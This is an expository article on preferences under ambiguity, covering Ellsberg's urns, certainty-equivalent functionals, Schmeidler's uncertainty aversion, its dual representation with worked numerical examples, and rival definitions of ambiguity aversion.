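# Quasiconvexity, superadditivity and positive homogeneity in preferences under ambiguity

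## Acts, utility profiles and sure equivalents

In decision theory, an agent faces risk when the relevant probabilities are known, as in a bet on a fair coin, and ambiguity when they are not, as in a bet on whether a new vaccine works or a court will uphold a law. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice since the 1950s, treats both the same way. The agent assigns a probability to every event, from a known frequency or from personal judgement, and ranks prospects by their probability-weighted average utility.

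Many people's choices do not fit that account under ambiguity, and since the 1980s theorists have developed more general decision rules. Most of these rules use a single function to assign each uncertain prospect its sure equivalent, the guaranteed level of utility that the agent finds equally good. The mathematical properties of that function reflect the agent's attitude to ambiguity, such as its value at a mixture of two prospects or its response when every outcome improves by the same amount.

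### Ellsberg's urns

This literature began with a set of choices described by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn, and nothing otherwise. Within each urn, most people are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. But whichever colour they bet on, they prefer to bet on the first urn rather than the second.

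No prior, meaning a probability distribution over the possible draws, is consistent with these choices under expected utility. If $100 has utility 4 and winning nothing has utility 0, a bet on the known urn has an expected utility of ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. If the agent assigns probability p(R) to drawing red from the unknown urn, the bet on red there is worth 4p(R) and the bet on black is worth 4(1 − p(R)). Preferring the known urn for both colors requires 4p(R) < 2 and 4(1 − p(R)) < 2, but adding these inequalities gives 4 < 4, which is a contradiction. Any other utilities that rank $100 above nothing lead to the same contradiction.

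Ellsberg's better-known version uses only one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, which implies p(B) < 1/3. Most also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", which implies 2/3 > 1 − p(B), and so p(B) > 1/3. The only difference between the two pairs of bets is that yellow wins for both bets in the second pair. Under the sure-thing principle, one of Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility, a change common to both options should not affect their ranking.

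These were thought experiments. Ellsberg put the bets to colleagues and seminar audiences and gave them time to reconsider, because he wanted people who violated the axioms deliberately. Paul Samuelson obeyed the axioms, but Savage himself violated them, at least when Ellsberg last tested him. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that an observer cannot infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, "yet the behavior is deliberate and orderly". Many people seemed to him to act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates. A minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which is also inconsistent with any prior (the inequalities above are reversed), and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable. A general theory must therefore allow for people who seek ambiguity as well as people who avoid it.

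### States, acts and mixtures

The standard setting for such a theory is named after Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, who first used a setting of this type in 1963. Its present form is due to Peter Fishburn, as Strzalecki (2011) notes in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*. The setting starts from a set S of states of the world, exactly one of which is true. For the unknown urn there are two states, "red comes out" and "black comes out". A consequence is a lottery with known odds over prizes, and a sure prize counts as a lottery with only one outcome. An act is a rule f that assigns a consequence f(s) to each state s. A constant act gives the same consequence in every state, so the agent knows which lottery it gives without knowing which state is true.

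The setting separates uncertainty about the state, which has no given probabilities, from uncertainty within each state's lottery, whose probabilities are known. It also defines the average of two acts. For a weight α between 0 and 1, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g is the act that yields the lottery αf(s) + (1 − α)g(s) in each state s. This is like tossing a coin with known odds after the state is realized to decide whether f or g pays.

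The utility profile of an act f, written φ or u(f), lists the utilities that f yields, one for each state. With the utilities above and the red state listed first, the bet on red from the unknown urn has the profile (4, 0) and the bet on black has the profile (0, 4). A half-and-half mixture of the two bets gives the agent a fifty-fifty lottery for $100 whichever color comes out, so its profile is (2, 2). This mixture is a constant act, and it offers exactly what a bet on the known urn offers.

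So an agent who prefers the known urn prefers (2, 2) to both (0, 4) and (4, 0), and is indifferent between the last two. Mixing the two bets equally gives (2, 2), which hedges against the unknown proportion because its utility doesn't depend on it. These three profiles illustrate most of the theory.

### Four axioms and one function

Write f ≽ g when the agent finds f at least as good as g. Cerreia-Vioglio, Ghirardato and colleagues (2011), in *Rational preferences under ambiguity*, start from four axioms:

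- Weak order. The agent can compare any two acts, the comparisons are transitive, and the agent is not indifferent among everything.
- Monotonicity. If f(s) ≽ g(s) in every state s, then f ≽ g.
- Risk independence. For constant acts x, y and z, if x ≽ y then λx + (1 − λ)z ≽ λy + (1 − λ)z for every weight λ above 0 and up to 1.
- Archimedean continuity. If f is strictly better than g and g strictly better than h, then some mixture of f and h is strictly better than g and some other mixture of them is strictly worse than g.

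Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call only the first two "rational". They argue for monotonicity on the grounds that an act that does better whatever happens should be preferred, even when the probabilities are unknown. The other two are tailored to the setting. Preferences that satisfy all four are called MBA, for monotone, Bernoullian and Archimedean.

The central result is that an agent satisfies the four axioms if and only if there are a utility function u on consequences and a function I on utility profiles such that

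f ≽ g exactly when I(u(f)) ≥ I(u(g)).

Here u is non-constant and affine (the utility of a lottery is the expected utility of its prizes). The certainty-equivalent functional I is continuous, normalised (I(k) = k for every sure level k) and monotone (a profile at least as good in every state has at least as high a value).

On constant acts, the axioms reduce to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem, which supplies u. By monotonicity, any act f lies between the best and the worst of its own consequences. Continuity then guarantees that the agent is indifferent between f and some mixture x_f of those two consequences, which is a sure equivalent of f. We define I by I(u(f)) = u(x_f). This is well defined because two acts with the same utility profile are equally good state by state, so monotonicity applied in both directions makes the agent indifferent between them,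 and their sure equivalents are equally good.

Because u is affine, the profile of αf + (1 − α)g is αu(f) + (1 − α)u(g). Mixing acts therefore averages their profiles, so a condition on how the agent chooses among mixtures becomes a condition on the shape of I. An experimenter could in principle observe someone violating an axiom, since it is a condition on choices, but nobody observes I directly. Theorists pair each axiom with a property of I by proving that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when I has the property. The simplest example is the monotonicity axiom, which is paired with the monotonicity of I. Normalisation has no axiom of its own because it only fixes the units in which I measures value.

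The axioms determine u only up to the choice of zero and scale, and each choice of u determines a unique I. If u is replaced by λu + μ, with λ > 0, the new functional gives a profile b the value λI((b − μ)/λ) + μ. A formula for I is therefore relative to a particular choice of u, unless shifting or positively rescaling a profile always shifts or rescales the value of I by the same amount.

### Expected utility as the benchmark

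In expected utility theory I is linear. There is a prior p such that I(φ) is the average of φ under p, the sum over states of p(s)φ(s). The corresponding axiom is full independence, under which mixing two acts with any third act, constant or not, preserves their ranking. Risk independence is the same condition restricted to constant acts, and Ellsberg's urns show why the restriction matters. The typical agent is indifferent between (4, 0) and (0, 4). Mixing each half and half with (0, 4) turns the first into (2, 2) and leaves the second unchanged. Full independence would therefore require indifference between (2, 2) and (0, 4), but most people strictly prefer (2, 2).

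The four axioms do not constrain attitudes to ambiguity beyond that restricted independence. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2009), in *A more robust definition of multiple priors*, work with nearly the same class, under a somewhat stronger continuity condition, and stress that its axioms "do not restrict ambiguity attitudes in any way". Virtually every rule that economists use in applications belongs to this class, so it is a good neutral starting point, but one can predict very little from membership alone.

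### Second-order expected utility

One member of the class is simple enough to compute by hand. Second-order expected utility keeps a single prior q and adds an increasing function h:

I(φ) = h⁻¹(E_q[h(φ)]),

where E_q is the average under q. The agent first works out the expected utility of the lottery in each state, then transforms these numbers by h, averages them across the states, and finally undoes the transformation so that the answer is again in units of utility. Several theorists, William Neilson and Robert Nau among them, have given the rule axioms. If h is a straight line, the rule is expected utility. If h is concave, the agent dislikes variation across states more than equally probable variation inside a lottery.

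Let h be the square root, and let q give each colour probability ½, as indifference between the colours requires. Fabbri, Principi and Stanca (2024) also use the square root as an example in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes*. For the bet on black from the unknown urn, the square roots of 0 and 4 are 0 and 2, their average is 1, and squaring gives I(0, 4) = 1. By symmetry, I(4, 0) = 1. For the known urn, 0 and 4 are averaged within each state before h is applied, so I(2, 2) = 2. The agent therefore prefers the known urn for both colours, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did.

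| Rule | (0, 4) | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, prior (½, ½) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected utility, prior (¼, ¾) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second-order, h(t) = √t, q = (½, ½) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second-order, h(t) = t², q = (½, ½) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 |

Under expected utility, the values of (0, 4) and (4, 0) sum to 4 for any prior, so they cannot both be below 2. With a strictly concave h and equal weights, both are below 2. The convex function in the last row matches the minority's preference for the unknown urn.

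The square-root formula also shows why I and u must be specified together. Adding 5 to every utility changes (0, 4) to (5, 9). The act and its sure equivalent are unchanged, but the utility of the sure equivalent is now 1 + 5 = 6. Applying the square-root formula to (5, 9) would instead give about 6.85, the value that a different, less cautious agent would assign to the act.

The rule handles the three-colour urn less well. If the state is the colour of the ball, each bet pays either 4 or 0 in each state. The rule then ranks red above black exactly when q(R) > q(B), and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow" exactly when q(B) > q(R), so no q gives both preferences. Without lotteries with known odds, second-order expected utility behaves like ordinary expected utility with the utility function h(u). Strzalecki makes this point about multiplier preferences, a special case, and adds that distinguishing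 them from expected utility requires a setting with more than one source of uncertainty.

Redescribing the states solves this problem. Suppose the state is the composition of the urn, with only two equally weighted possibilities, no black balls or 60. A bet on red is now a constant act worth 4/3. A bet on black has the profile (0, 8/3), which the square-root rule values at 2/3. "Black or yellow" is worth a constant 8/3, or about 2.67, and "red or yellow" has the profile (4, 4/3), worth about 2.49. The rule therefore gives both of the usual preferences, for red over black and for "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". The choice of states is thus a modelling decision that determines whether this rule fits the best-known piece of evidence.

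### What u and I each carry

In the pair (I, u), u captures the agent's attitude to risk, because constant acts involve only known odds and I returns their utility unchanged. I captures the attitude to ambiguity. Suppose that u($z) = 0.4√z, which gives $100 the utility 4 and $0 the utility 0. A bet on the known urn has utility 2 and is as good as $25 for sure. A bet on the unknown urn has the value 1 under the square-root rule and is as good as $6.25 for sure. An agent neutral to both risk and ambiguity would value either bet at $50. For the unknown urn, risk aversion therefore lowers the sure equivalent by $25, and ambiguity aversion lowers it by a further $18.75. Strzalecki proposes measuring people's attitudes in the same order, first inferring the curvature of u from the sure sum that matches the known urn, then recovering the additional parameter from the sum that matches the unknown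 urn.

Risk independence imposes expected utility on all choices with known odds. People are known to depart from expected utility in those choices too, most famously in the ones Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi concede that the assumption is not innocuous.

The other qualification is that I reflects the agent's beliefs as well as the agent's attitude to ambiguity. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi define an agent's relevant priors as, roughly, the smallest set of priors such that the agent finds f at least as good as g whenever f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every prior in the set. They then compute this set for agents who use the smooth ambiguity model, a relative of second-order expected utility in which the agent averages over candidate priors instead of over states. There are two states, and each agent gives equal weight to two candidate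 priors, under which the first state has probability ¾ or ¼. If the transforming function is a power function with curvature 2, the relevant priors put the probability of that state between 0.30 and 0.70. With curvature 3 the range widens to roughly 0.27 to 0.73. With an exponential function it is always 0.25 to 0.75, however strong the curvature. So for power functions, changing the curvature, which looks like a matter of taste alone, also changes the relevant priors, and an observer cannot treat the curvature as a measure of ambiguity aversion alone.

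### Mixing, adding, scaling

Everything beyond the four axioms concerns the shape of I. The properties that theorists study can be grouped by the operation they describe. The first operation is mixing, which Ellsberg's urns already involve. Properties of mixing concern how the value of (2, 2) compares with the values of (0, 4) and (4, 0), and, in general, whether an agent gains or loses by averaging two profiles. The best known is quasiconcavity, under which a mixture is worth at least as much as the worse of its two components.

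In an example from Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, an agent whose utility is linear in money is indifferent between $3 for sure and a bet that pays $10 if an ambiguous event occurs and nothing otherwise. If every payment rises by $1,000, many older models imply that the agent is still indifferent, now between $1,003 for sure and a bet that pays $1,010 or $1,000. An agent who worries less about ambiguity when better off would now choose the bet. Constant superadditivity allows this choice, because it requires only that a sure gain raise the value of a profile by at least the amount of the gain. Superadditivity extends the comparison to the sum of any two profiles, both of which may be uncertain.

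If we instead multiply every payment in the original bet by 100, the agent chooses between $300 for sure and a bet that pays $1,000 or nothing. Under the older models, the agent must again be indifferent. Positive superhomogeneity allows the agent to prefer the larger bet, because it requires only that shrinking a profile toward zero shrink its value at least in proportion. Proportions depend on where zero is, and the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so Fabbri and colleagues set the utility of the worst available consequence to 0.

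## Preference for mixing: quasiconcavity and quasiconvexity

Most people value the hedge (2, 2) above both of the bets, (0, 4) and (4, 0), that go into it. David Schmeidler turned that preference into a general axiom in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989) and called it uncertainty aversion. Write f ~ g when the agent is indifferent between f and g. The axiom is:

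if f ~ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f for every weight α between 0 and 1.

An agent whose preferences are quasiconcave is never worse off mixing two equally good acts, f and g. The usual defence is that mixing evens out utility across the states, because g may do well where f does badly. If both do badly in the same states, there is nothing to even out, and quasiconcavity then requires only that mixing do no harm.

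### From the axiom to the shape of I

The axiom covers only acts that are equally good. Quasiconcavity covers any two profiles:

I(αφ + (1 − α)ψ) ≥ min{I(φ), I(ψ)}.

The two conditions are equivalent under the four basic axioms. One direction is immediate, because if I is quasiconcave and f ~ g, both terms in the minimum equal I(u(f)), so the mixture is worth at least that much.

For the other direction, suppose that the axiom holds but quasiconcavity fails. Then there are profiles φ and ψ with I(φ) ≥ I(ψ), and a mixture m of the two with I(m) < I(ψ). Along the straight line from m to φ, the value starts below I(ψ) and ends at or above it, so by continuity it equals I(ψ) at some point φ′. Since m lies between φ′ and ψ, it is a mixture of two equally good profiles, and the axiom gives I(m) ≥ I(ψ), which contradicts I(m) < I(ψ).

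Schmeidler's wording was slightly stronger, requiring the mixture to be at least as good as g whenever f ≽ g. The proof shows that this version follows from the weaker one. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Wealth Effects*, list the equivalence as a standard result under the name Convexity. The name comes from the fact that I is quasiconcave exactly when, for every level c, the profiles worth at least c form a convex set.

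Suppose an agent facing Ellsberg's unknown urn thinks the probability p of red lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and values each act at its lowest expected utility over that range (the maxmin rule). The bet on black, (0, 4), has expected utility 4(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 1.2. The bet on red, (4, 0), has expected utility 4p, which is lowest at p = 0.3, where it also equals 1.2. The even mixture (2, 2) is worth 2 whatever p is. Uneven mixtures fall in between. For example, (1, 3) is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6.

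Mixing helps this agent because the agent values the whole mixture under a single worst prior, but values the two bets separately under different worst priors. Under any given prior, the mixture's expected utility is the average of the two bets' expected utilities.

### Which way the sign goes

The word "convex" causes confusion here. An ambiguity-averse agent has convex preferences and a quasiconcave value function. If we measure losses instead of values, by L(φ) = −I(φ), the inequality turns round:

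L(αφ + (1 − α)ψ) ≤ max{L(φ), L(ψ)}.

Work on financial risk usually measures losses or prices, so the same agent's preference for mixing appears there as quasiconvexity. Giammarino (2011), in *Indifference Pricing with Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, studied the highest price that an uncertainty averse agent would pay to get rid of an uncertain monetary prospect, and proved that this price is a quasiconvex risk measure. This means the agent would never pay more to get rid of a mixture of two prospects than to get rid of the worse one.

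If the value function is instead quasiconvex, a mixture is worth at most as much as the better of its components, so an agent never gains by mixing two equally good acts. An agent who takes the highest expected utility over probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 values each bet at 2.8 and the mixture at 2. Second-order expected utility with h(t) = t² gave a similar pattern. These agents seek ambiguity, like Ellsberg's minority. Under expected utility, I is linear and therefore both quasiconcave and quasiconvex, so the agent neither gains nor loses by mixing equally good acts.

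One person may show both attitudes. *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (2019) describes a later example of Ellsberg's with ten colours in each urn, in equal proportions in one and in unknown proportions in the other. Ellsberg noted that many people would rather bet on a given colour from the unknown urn. If the agent regards the colours symmetrically, the ten bets on the unknown urn are equally good, and mixing them in equal parts gives the same thing as a bet on the known urn. A quasiconcave I therefore rules this preference out, even for someone who avoids the unknown urn when there are only two colours. Changing only the number of colours may thus be enough to make a person violate Schmeidler's axiom.

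### The dual formula

Quasiconcave functionals have a second description, in which priors reappear. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty averse preferences*, proved a representation theorem for the whole class of preferences that satisfy Schmeidler's axiom along with the basic ones. Many of the rules that economists use in applications are special cases. Write ∫φ dp for the expected utility of φ under the prior p, and define

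G(t, p) = sup{I(φ) : ∫φ dp ≤ t}.

This is the highest value that a profile can have if its expected utility under p is at most t. The theorem recovers I from G:

I(φ) = inf over p of G(∫φ dp, p).

Consumer theory has the same structure. If p lists the prices of utility in the various states and t is the agent's income, then G(t, p) is the indirect utility function, the most utility the agent can achieve on that budget. The formula recovers the agent's preferences by minimizing G(t, p) over prices for each profile, with t set to the income just large enough to buy the profile at those prices.

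Half of the formula, that the infimum is at least I(φ), holds for any I. For every prior p, φ is one of the profiles whose expected utility under p is at most ∫φ dp, so G(∫φ dp, p) ≥ I(φ).

The other half needs a prior at which G is no higher than I(φ), and this is where quasiconcavity matters. Take finitely many states, and let utilities range over all real numbers. Let B be the set of profiles strictly better than φ. Quasiconcavity makes B convex, continuity makes it open, and φ lies outside it. By the separating hyperplane theorem there are weights w(s), not all zero, such that every profile ψ in B has a larger weighted sum than φ:

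Σ w(s)ψ(s) > Σ w(s)φ(s).

None of the weights can be negative. By monotonicity, a profile in B stays in B when its utility in one state rises by any amount, but if that state had a negative weight, a large enough increase would bring the weighted sum below that of φ. We can therefore rescale the weights to add up to 1, which makes them a prior p*. Every profile whose expected utility under p* is no higher than that of φ lies outside B, so it is worth at most I(φ). Hence G(∫φ dp*, p*) = I(φ), and the infimum is attained at p*.

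The formula fails without quasiconcavity, as the rule with h(t) = t² shows. At p = ½, a budget of 2 buys (2, 2), but it also buys (4, 0), which this agent values at 2.83. G is even higher at other priors, so the formula returns 2.83 for (2, 2), whose actual value is 2.

Three properties of G follow from its definition. It is increasing in t, because a larger budget allows more profiles. Its infimum over p is t, as we see by applying the formula to the constant profile t. It is also jointly quasiconvex in (t, p). Let (t, p) be the average of two pairs (t₁, p₁) and (t₂, p₂) with weights α and 1 − α. A profile that costs more than t₁ at prices p₁ and more than t₂ at prices p₂ also costs more than t at prices p. So any profile the agent can afford at the averaged pair is affordable at at least one of the original pairs, and G(t, p) is at most the larger of G(t₁, p₁) and G(t₂, p₂). This argument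 doesn't use quasiconcavity of I.

We can also start from a function G that is increasing in t and compute I from the formula. For a fixed p, the profiles with G(∫φ dp, p) ≥ c lie on one side of a hyperplane, so they form a convex set. The profiles with I(φ) ≥ c are those that lie in all of these sets, one for each p. An intersection of convex sets is convex, so I is quasiconcave. Cerreia-Vioglio (2011), in *Objective Rationality and Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, states the full theorem for agents whose utilities are unbounded in both directions. The three properties above, together with two continuity conditions, characterise the functions G that can occur, and G is unique for each choice of u.

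### The square-root rule in full

Second-order expected utility with h(t) = √t and equal weights values a profile (a, b) at ((√a + √b)/2)², where a and b are at least 0. Let p be the probability of the first state. To find G, we maximise this value subject to pa + (1 − p)b ≤ t. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

√a + √b = √(pa) × 1/√p + √((1 − p)b) × 1/√(1 − p) ≤ √(pa + (1 − p)b) × √(1/p + 1/(1 − p)).

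The first factor on the right is at most √t, and the second equals 1/√(p(1 − p)). Equality is possible, by choosing a and b in proportion to 1/p² and 1/(1 − p)² and spending the whole budget. Squaring and dividing by 4 gives

G(t, p) = t / (4p(1 − p)).

At p = ½ this is simply t. As p moves away from ½, the denominator shrinks and G rises above t.

The profile (1, 4) has expected utility p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p, so the formula gives the minimum of (4 − 3p)/(4p(1 − p)) over p.

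| p | Expected utility, 4 − 3p | Factor, 1/(4p(1 − p)) | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.60 | 2.20 | 1.04 | 2.29 |
| 2/3 | 2.00 | 1.125 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.90 | 1.30 | 2.78 | 3.61 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives 3p² − 8p + 4 = 0, whose only root between 0 and 1 is p = 2/3. The minimum is 2 × 9/8 = 2.25, which matches the direct calculation, ((1 + 2)/2)². A more pessimistic prior lowers the expected utility of (1, 4) but raises the factor that multiplies it, and at 2/3 the two effects balance.

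The minimising prior also gives the slope of the agent's indifference curve. At (1, 4), a small gain in the first state raises I twice as much as an equal gain in the second, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. For small changes around (1, 4), the agent therefore behaves like an expected utility maximiser with that prior. Around (2, 2), the prior would put ½ on each state.

For the bet on black, (0, 4), the expected utility is 4(1 − p) and G equals 1/p, which falls toward 1, the value of the bet, as p approaches 1. At p = 1 the factor is infinite, so no prior attains the infimum. This is possible because utilities here cannot be negative, whereas in the separation argument they could be any real number.

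Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the minimising prior to portfolio choice in *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity*. Their investor knows a stock's volatility but not its expected return, and learns about the return from prices. If the investor applies the smooth ambiguity model directly, a plan that is optimal today may no longer look optimal after some learning. The dual formula splits the problem into an outer minimisation over priors about the return and an inner expected utility problem, which stays consistent over time under Bayesian updating. The investor then behaves like someone neutral to ambiguity whose prior is tilted toward low returns, and holds less of the risky asset. For fund managers who are rewarded more for gains than they are penalised for losses, this tilt also narrows the range of situations in which they gamble.

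### G as an index of ambiguity aversion

To call G an index, we need a way of comparing agents, which Paolo Ghirardato and Massimo Marinacci supplied in *Ambiguity Made Precise* (2002). Agent 1 is more ambiguity averse than agent 2 if, whenever agent 1 finds an act f at least as good as a constant act x, agent 2 does too. When f is also constant, this condition implies that the agents rank lotteries identically, so we can give them the same u. Taking x to be agent 1's sure equivalent for f then gives I₁(φ) ≤ I₂(φ) for every profile φ.

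A lower G means more ambiguity aversion, just as a lower I does. If I₁ ≤ I₂ everywhere, then G₁ ≤ G₂ everywhere, because G₁ and G₂ are suprema of I₁ and I₂ over the same set of profiles. Conversely, if G₁ ≤ G₂ everywhere, the dual formula gives I₁ ≤ I₂.

G is always at least t, because the constant profile t fits within a budget of t under every prior. An agent who looks only at the worst state has G(t, p) = t for every prior p. An expected utility maximiser with prior q and unbounded utilities has G(t, q) = t, but G is infinite at every other prior because the agent could achieve any value on a fixed budget by trading at prices that differ from q. For the agent with priors from 0.3 to 0.7, again with unbounded utilities, G is t inside that range and infinite outside it. The excess of G over t measures how far the agent discounts p when choosing.

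The ordering is only partial. For example, neither the square-root agent nor the worst-case agent is more ambiguity averse than the other. The square-root agent has the lower G outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7, except at 0 and 1, and the worst-case agent has the lower G inside it, except at ½. So the square-root agent values the bet (0, 4) less than the worst-case agent does (1 versus 1.2), but values (1, 4) more (2.25 versus 1.9).

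G also combines the agent's information with the agent's attitude toward ambiguity. Cerreia-Vioglio separates the two by giving the agent two rankings. One is incomplete and contains only the comparisons that the agent can defend objectively. In this ranking, f ranks at least as high as g when f has at least as high an expected utility under every prior in a set C. The other ranking is complete and governs the choices that the agent has to make. Suppose that the complete ranking satisfies Schmeidler's axiom and never contradicts the incomplete one, and that, for each constant act x, there is a ceiling on how attractive an act can be without being objectively at least as good as x. Then the complete ranking has the dual form, and G takes finite values only at priors in C. For the unknown urn, C could be the set of all averages of the possible compositions, and G would then determine how much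 each of these priors counts.

### Rival definitions of ambiguity aversion

Schmeidler's axiom became the standard definition of ambiguity aversion, even in settings where it is hard to apply. When acts give plain prizes instead of lotteries, the agent never chooses among the mixtures that the axiom concerns. Researchers in such settings relied on the axiom's implication for Schmeidler's own decision rule, Choquet expected utility. This rule replaces the prior with a capacity v, which gives each event a weight between 0 and 1 but need not be additive. A bet that yields utility 4 if an event A occurs and 0 otherwise is worth 4v(A). Under this rule, Schmeidler's axiom holds exactly when v is convex, meaning that v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B.

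In *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, Epstein (1999) objected that convexity has little to do with the behaviour it is supposed to capture. His argument uses two capacities for Ellsberg's three-colour urn, with the colours labelled here as red, black and yellow.

| Event | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 8/24 | 2/24 |
| Black, and likewise yellow | 7/24 | 4/24 |
| Black or yellow | 13/24 | 8/24 |
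| Red or black, and likewise red or yellow | 12/24 | 12/24 |

Agent 1 makes both of the usual choices, red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". But v is not convex, because the weights of black and yellow sum to 14/24, while the weight of "black or yellow" is only 13/24. Agent 2 has a convex capacity and makes the opposite choice both times. So convexity is neither necessary nor sufficient for the usual choices.

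Agent 2 is the less convincing example because it gives red a weight of 1/12 despite knowing that a third of the balls are red. We could require v to match the known frequencies, so that red gets 1/3 and "black or yellow" gets 2/3, and to treat black and yellow alike. Convexity then implies that black gets at most 1/3 and "red or yellow" at most 2/3, so the agent can no longer prefer the ambiguous bets. Epstein proves the related result that an agent who takes the worst case over a set of priors is uncertainty averse if those priors all agree on the unambiguous events.

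If we make the same correction to Agent 1, raising the weight of "black or yellow" to 2/3, the agent still makes both of Ellsberg's choices, but v is still not convex, because the separate weights of red and black add up to 15/24, while "red or black" has a weight of only 12/24. If we now offer this agent lotteries, the bet on red is worth 1.33, the bet on black 1.17, and an even mixture of the two only 1, so the agent still loses by mixing.

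That loss is hard to defend, though. The chance of winning ranges from 0 to 2/3 for the bet on black and from 1/6 to 1/2 for the mixture, depending on the composition of the urn. Someone who dislikes unknown odds has little reason to prefer the wider range. A four-colour urn that Epstein takes from Zhang raises the same doubt. Red and blue balls together make up half of the urn, as do green and blue balls, and the rest are white. A cautious agent gives each event only the probability that these facts guarantee. Bets on "red or blue" and on "green or blue" are then worth 2 each, but their even mixture is worth 1, because nothing guarantees any blue balls. Yet the mixture wins with probability exactly ½ whatever the composition. Both examples show that an agent can avoid ambiguity and violate the axiom, but in both the agent looks mistaken once mixtures are on offer. Epstein objected to the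 widespread use of Schmeidler's definition, not to the definition itself.

Epstein's alternative starts from a list of events that the modeller takes to be unambiguous. An agent is uncertainty averse if some benchmark agent with a single prior exists and the first agent shares every preference the benchmark agent has for an unambiguous act over another act. The benchmark agent must judge acts by the probabilities they give to each outcome but need not maximise expected utility, so Allais's choices don't count as a sign of uncertainty aversion. The usual choices in the three-colour urn meet this definition, with probability 1/3 for each colour as the benchmark prior. The reversed choices violate it. If the agent prefers "red or black" to "black or yellow", the benchmark prior must make red more likely than yellow. The agent must then prefer red to yellow, but in the reversed choices the agent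 prefers yellow. The main drawback of this approach, as Epstein concedes, is that the list of unambiguous events comes from outside the theory.

Ghirardato and Marinacci's comparison leads to another definition, with expected utility as the benchmark. An agent is ambiguity averse if there is a prior q with I(φ) ≤ ∫φ dq for every profile φ. For the rules in common use, this condition is weaker than Schmeidler's axiom. Agent 1 satisfies it because a prior of 1/3 for each colour gives every event at least as much weight as v does. Second-order expected utility with a concave h satisfies it by Jensen's inequality, and the worst-case rule does because any prior in the set can serve as q.

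Neither condition implies the other. Let utilities run from 0 to 4, and let I(a, b) = (0.4a + 0.6b)/(1 − 0.05(a − b)). I is normalised and monotone, and its indifference curves are straight lines, so it is quasiconcave. But the weight on the first state in small gambles rises with the agent's utility, from 0.45 around (1, 1) to 0.55 around (3, 3), so no single q bounds I everywhere. This agent never ranks a mixture below both of the options mixed, but has no fixed prior against which we could call the agent's other choices cautious.

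These comparisons are also of little use when all the acts are ambiguous. Grant (2004) points out that work in Epstein's tradition determines which of two acts is more ambiguous only when one of them is unambiguous. A comparison with a benchmark is enough to test whether people value bets less when the odds are unknown, as in Ellsberg's urn examples. Schmeidler's axiom instead concerns whether the agent gains by hedging, and only this axiom provides the convex sets on which the dual formula depends.

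### When the coin is tossed

In Schmeidler's mixtures, the coin is tossed after the state is realized. Suppose instead that the coin is tossed first, to decide which of the two ambiguous bets, red or black, the agent holds. The agent with priors between 0.3 and 0.7 values each bet at 1.2, so the toss adds no value if the agent evaluates the bets after it. If the coin is tossed after the draw, the mixture is worth 2.

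Anscombe and Aumann assumed that the order of the coin toss and the draw makes no difference. If so, the agent can remove the ambiguity from the unknown urn by tossing a coin to choose the colour. This is as good as (2, 2), and so as good as a bet on the known urn. People who can choose their colour but still avoid the unknown urn are either not thinking of the coin or not treating it as a hedge.

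The order also matters for experiments, which often ask many questions and pay out on one picked at random. If one question is about betting on red and another about betting on black, a subject who treats the random pick as a hedge can choose the unknown urn both times and face no ambiguity overall, so the experiment would not detect the subject's aversion. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) derive a version of Choquet expected utility in which the randomising device resolves first. Under their assumptions, random payment gives subjects a reason to answer truthfully. Ambiguity aversion is then a dislike of letting an ambiguous event decide between unambiguous acts, and it is stronger than in Schmeidler's model.

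An early coin may even make an agent worse off. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, consider two bets, one that the temperature in Athens is at least 20°C and one that the temperature in Beijing is. An agent who knows little about either city has to think about only one ambiguous event when holding either bet alone. If a coin decides which bet to hold, the agent has to think about both events and still ends up with an ambiguous bet. Akita and Nakamura therefore assume that people dislike such coins, and that they prefer a late coin to an early one.

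In their model, the agent can narrow the set of priors at a cost, for example by thinking harder, and then takes the worst case over the narrowed set. The agent chooses the set with the highest value net of that cost. Suppose each bet yields utility 4 or 0, the chance of a warm day in each city lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent can narrow either range to 0.45 to 0.55 at a cost of 0.4. A bet on Athens or Beijing alone is worth 1.2 without narrowing and 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4 with it. If a coin picks the city and the agent must decide what to narrow before the toss, narrowing neither range gives 1.2, narrowing one gives ½ × 1.8 + ½ × 1.2 − 0.4 = 1.1, and narrowing both gives 1. The best the agent can do is 1.2, which is 0.2 less than the value of either bet alone.

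With the unknown urn, tossing the coin early does not lower the value, because the bets on red and black depend on the same unknown proportion. At the same cost, one narrowing serves both bets, so the value is 1.4 with or without the early toss. Tossing the coin late still gives a value of 2.

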